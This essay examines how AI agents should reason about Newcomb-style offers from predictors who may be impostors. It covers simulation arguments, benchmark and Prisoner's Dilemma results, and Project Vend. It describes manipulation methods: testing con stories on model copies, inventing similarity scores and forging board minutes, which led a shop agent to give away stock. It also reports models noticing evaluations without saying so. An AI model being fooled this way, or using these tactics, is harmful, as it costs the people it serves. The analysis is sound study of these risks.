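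Developers routinely run their models on test questions, so it is fairly ordinary for a developer to claim it knows what its model will choose. The same claim from a stranger is more doubtful, and much of the doubt is about who the stranger is. Suppose the developer can predict 99% of the model's choices and anyone else would be guessing. The model then receives a message that offers it Newcomb's boxes and claims to come from the developer. If one such message in 100 is authentic, there is about a 1% chance that the contents of box B track the model's choice. That is ten times the threshold for taking only box B, provided the money is real. If only one in 10,000 is authentic, the chance falls below the threshold and the model should take both boxes.

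Some strangers can predict the model too. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can pay to ask a closed model the same question a thousand times. A stranger can prove this ability quickly by sealing a word-for-word forecast of the model's answer. Nobody could guess 200 words by luck, so one match would be better evidence than a long run of correct guesses between two boxes, as long as the stranger couldn't see or alter the answer.

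But the ability to predict the model also makes a dishonest stranger more dangerous, because a con artist with a copy can test stories on it first. If one version of a story in 1,000 persuades the model to pay, someone who tries 1,000 versions has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every other copy. An agent that is a program should therefore worry less about whether strangers can predict it and more about whether they are honest.

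### Noise, hidden instructions and updates

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A predictor could run the model once and copy its answer, or run it many times and predict the more common answer. The table shows how often each method would be right.

| Chance that the model takes one box | Accuracy from one run | Accuracy from many runs |
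|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the model takes one box 90% of the time, a predictor that uses many runs will always say "one box", so it will be wrong whenever the model takes both. Neal describes the same problem with people who randomise. Someone who has decided to take one box with a probability of 80%, and knows that the predictor can see this, can work out before making the random draw that box B is full.

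Box B's contents then depend on the model's general tendency, not on the draw. A model that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, while one that does so 90% of the time gets an average of $1,000,100. Nozick's original version prevents this by leaving box B empty for anyone who randomises, but that rule would penalise a language model that can't turn its randomness off.

Hidden context is a bigger problem for the predictor. A deployed model usually has instructions from the business using it, and it may have notes from earlier conversations. A stranger who runs a copy without them is predicting a different agent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) requires an exact copy of an AI agent to have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

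The model that answers a request may not be the one the user selected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 explains that when safety filters detect certain sensitive topics, Anthropic's apps pass the request to a different model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release. A predictor that had simulated Fable would then have simulated the wrong model. Updates cause a similar problem, because a predictor's perfect record with last month's version may be weak evidence that it can predict this month's.

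An imperfect copy can still be good enough, however. Taking only box B is worthwhile for an EDT agent if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. The counterfactual mugging is nearly as forgiving. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, whether the agent would pay or refuse, the average results are:

- a policy of paying: 0.5 × *R* × $10,000 − $50
- a policy of refusing: 0.5 × (1 − *R*) × $10,000

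Paying is the better policy once *R* exceeds 50.5%. A stranger who doesn't know the model's hidden instructions could easily exceed that threshold, unless the instructions cover this sort of offer.

### Neal's argument for one-boxing

CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, but Neal argues that it should recommend taking only one against a nearly perfect predictor. To be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because some people's choices depend on small accidents, such as whether a memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation.

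Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and would have the same thoughts as the original. Anyone facing the boxes therefore can't tell which of the two they are. Compared with taking both boxes, taking only box B has these effects:

- for the original: loses $1,000
- for the simulation: makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the original's box

If the agent has a 50% chance of being either version, its expected gain from one-boxing under CDT is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, without any backward causation. EDT also recommends one-boxing, but the expected gain under EDT is almost $999,000 if the predictor is nearly perfect. This is about twice as much because EDT also counts the other version's probable choice.

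If the chance of being the simulation is above about 0.1%, CDT recommends taking only one box, provided the simulation cares about the original's money. If it doesn't care, CDT recommends taking both. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the original and can never be sure that it isn't the original.

The result is less secure if the predictor runs several simulations and goes with the majority. Neal considers three simulations that each take one box with probability *p*, as does the original. One simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, so the gain from taking one box is:

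¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

The best value of *p* is about 99.98%, which earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. But the formula also implies that a CDT agent should take both boxes if it expects all its copies to do so, because its own choice could never change the majority. So a CDT agent can still end up with only $1,000 against a predictor that simulates it, depending on what the agent expects its copies to do.

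Neal says it is unclear whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human, and whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. But consciousness may matter less for a program than he suggests. A person who believes that simulations aren't conscious can conclude that they are the original, but a program can't use that argument unless it can check that it is conscious. If its input is the same in both runs, it will give the same answer, apart from any randomness.

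An easier way to predict some AI models is to read their published test results. If a model has given the same answer in every test, a stranger can forecast its next answer without running anything. According to Northeastern University, the philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models a survey designed for professional philosophers and found that the models often agreed with each other where the philosophers were split. An outsider might therefore predict one model fairly well from other models' answers. A predictor who uses either method runs no simulation that the model might be, so Neal would have a causal reasoner take both boxes.

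An agent that accepts Neal's argument therefore needs to know how the predictor works as well as how often it is right. An impostor can claim to run simulations. Neal also mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that there may be no original and no money, which would be a serious worry in practice. AI models have particular reason to consider this, because developers often test them with invented scenarios. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5, shows significant rates of awareness that it is being evaluated, and doesn't always put this into words.

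### Does a predictor that simulates tell lies?

The thought experiments assume that Omega never lies. *Omega lies*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that this is hard to reconcile with Omega predicting agents by simulating them. In Newcomb's problem, Omega tells the simulated agent that it has already made its prediction, but it is still running the simulation to make that prediction. In the counterfactual mugging, whenever the real coin lands heads, Omega has to tell the simulated agent that it landed tails, and the prediction works only if the simulated agent believes this.

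One reply is that Omega is talking about a different coin, which did land tails in the simulated world. That seems too generous, because the agent is supposed to care about real money, and a statement that is true only inside a simulation could mislead it about what its choice will do.

*Omega lies* has a better suggestion, which is for Omega to say that either it is simulating the agent to see how the agent responds, or this is reality and Omega has already made its prediction. Omega could say this to both the simulated and the real agent without deceiving either. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega could say, "Either the coin landed tails, or it landed heads and you are a simulation." A policy of paying is still worth $4,950 on average, because the new wording doesn't change any of the payments.

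The wording changes the problem for an agent that cares about what happens to it inside the simulation. One commenter argued that if simulated money counts as much as real money, and Omega has to run many simulations, the agent is probably in one of them and should take both boxes. Others would avoid this by stipulating that the simulated agent receives nothing. Another commenter thought that an agent who heard the honest version might care more about not being switched off than about winning a million dollars.

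Perhaps Omega can predict without simulating anyone. A programmer can sometimes see what a program will output without running it, and predicting that a cannonball flying east will land to the east takes very little modelling. Some people in the discussion replied that perfectly predicting something as complicated as a person's choice would need a model that does much the same work as the person's mind. *Omega lies* argues that even without a simulation, the predictor is still estimating how the agent would respond to a false statement that the agent believed because Omega made it.

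This matters when an agent decides what to count as honesty. An agent that requires a predictor never to lie to any of its copies will reject every predictor that simulates agents in the usual way, including ones that always pay. But if it excuses all false statements as necessary for prediction, an impostor can use the same excuse. It is more practical to judge a predictor by whether it makes the payments it promised, and to prefer one that uses the either/or wording.

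One commenter raised a further difficulty for CDT agents. An agent that reasons it may be a simulation needs some way to recognise copies of itself, and it is unclear whether a rough or encrypted simulation should count. UDT is meant to avoid this problem by having the agent consider how strongly other things in the world are correlated with its decision, so a prediction can matter even if it isn't a copy of the agent. However, nobody in the discussion had a complete method for calculating those correlations.

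### How language models answer these problems

Caspar Oesterheld and other researchers began testing language models on Newcomb-like problems in 2024. They found that more capable models were more likely to favor EDT's answers over CDT's. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

According to Epoch AI, the researchers' benchmark, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, of which 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would score 40% on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right.

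Current models clearly understand these problems well, but an agent needs more than that when it meets a stranger. Cooper and colleagues designed the questions around faithful predictions of a model's behavior and interactions with copies or near copies, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to tell a faithful prediction from a fake one.

Nobody appears to have tested that directly, by having AI agents deal with both real and fake predictors and measuring their gains and losses. The experiment would be fairly simple for a developer, who could act as the real predictor by running copies of the agent.

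The closest experiment is probably the one by Kundu and colleagues, which uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated. If the players are copies of each other, one player's choice is evidence of what the other will do, much as a choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence of what is in box B. (Neal thinks the comparison is loose, because nobody makes a prediction about an individual player.)

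The researchers told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asked each model to choose ten times at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the results varied a great deal:

| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating by somewhere between 60% and 80% |
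| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but fell back to never cooperating above that |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, with cooperation rising slowly |

The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated out of self-interest. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they differed on what the other player would do otherwise. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A self-interested model should then cooperate at scores above 33% if it assumes the other player would otherwise defect, or above 71% if it assumes the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what it does.

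The source of the score made little difference, which is the most worrying result for an agent that might meet impostors. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but wasn't available. With the payoffs above, someone who invents a high score and then defects makes $5 instead of $1, while the model that cooperates because of it gets nothing.

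The models were also poor judges of how similar another model was to them. When they read its reasoning and rated the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high, and they cooperated more reliably than when they were given a score by someone else. An impostor might therefore win a model's trust by imitating its writing style. These results come mostly from small or mid-sized models in a game with imaginary payoffs, so stronger models may be more careful when they control real money.

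### Agents that people have tried to fool

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with real money. The model, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt. It struggled, and Anthropic thought this was probably because it lacked the right tools. In the second phase, Claudius had better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and a second AI agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive.

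The results were mixed. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved. But a Wall Street Journal reporter, in an article carried by To Vima, writes that when Claudius ran a shop in the newspaper's office, it gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish and offered to buy stun guns. The journalists then staged a "boardroom coup" against Seymour Cash, using forged documents that included the minutes of a board meeting.

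Forged minutes are like a fake predictor's track record in that both would be persuasive if they were genuine. Claudius could have asked the people who set up the shop whether the board had met. Adding a supervisor helped less than one might expect, perhaps because the supervisor was also an AI agent that had to rely on what people told it. The journalists were trying to cause trouble and had plenty of time, so their success doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would cheat such an agent.

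Attackers can also try prompt injection, planting instructions in text that an agent will read in the hope that it will obey them. Newer models are harder to fool this way. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 when writing code, operating a computer and browsing the web.

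This is encouraging, but prompt injection differs from fake prediction. An agent can resist injection by refusing to follow instructions in the text it reads. A fake Omega can instead describe a game and let the agent work out that paying is the best policy. An agent that is very good at decision theory could therefore hand over the $100 even if it ignores every planted instruction.

### Rules about unverified claims

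Anthropic has published rules for this kind of situation in Claude's constitution, a document it trains its models to follow. Under these rules, Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic, and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. It should treat instructions in documents, search results and similar material as information, not as commands, and be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. It should also examine requests to loosen its usual restrictions more closely than requests to be more cautious.

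These rules work quite well against impostors. Anthropic can predict Claude, so an impostor has a reason to pose as Anthropic. But Anthropic rarely needs to contact Claude through unverified chat messages, and if it wants Claude to believe it, it can set up a channel that outsiders can't use. The rule about caution also helps, because an impostor gains little by persuading an agent to keep its money.

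However, the constitution is mainly about whose instructions Claude should follow, and a predictor doesn't have to claim authority over the agent. A stranger might truthfully say that it has studied thousands of Claude's answers and then lie about the coin. The rules would stop Claude from obeying this stranger as if it were Anthropic, but Claude would still have to judge how probable the story about the coin is and how much to risk on it.

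Even proof that a message comes from the developer wouldn't show that what it says is true. The constitution says Anthropic hopes to be honest with Claude but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios. So if Anthropic offered Claude two boxes, Claude could be confident that the prediction was good and still have reason to doubt that there was a million dollars.
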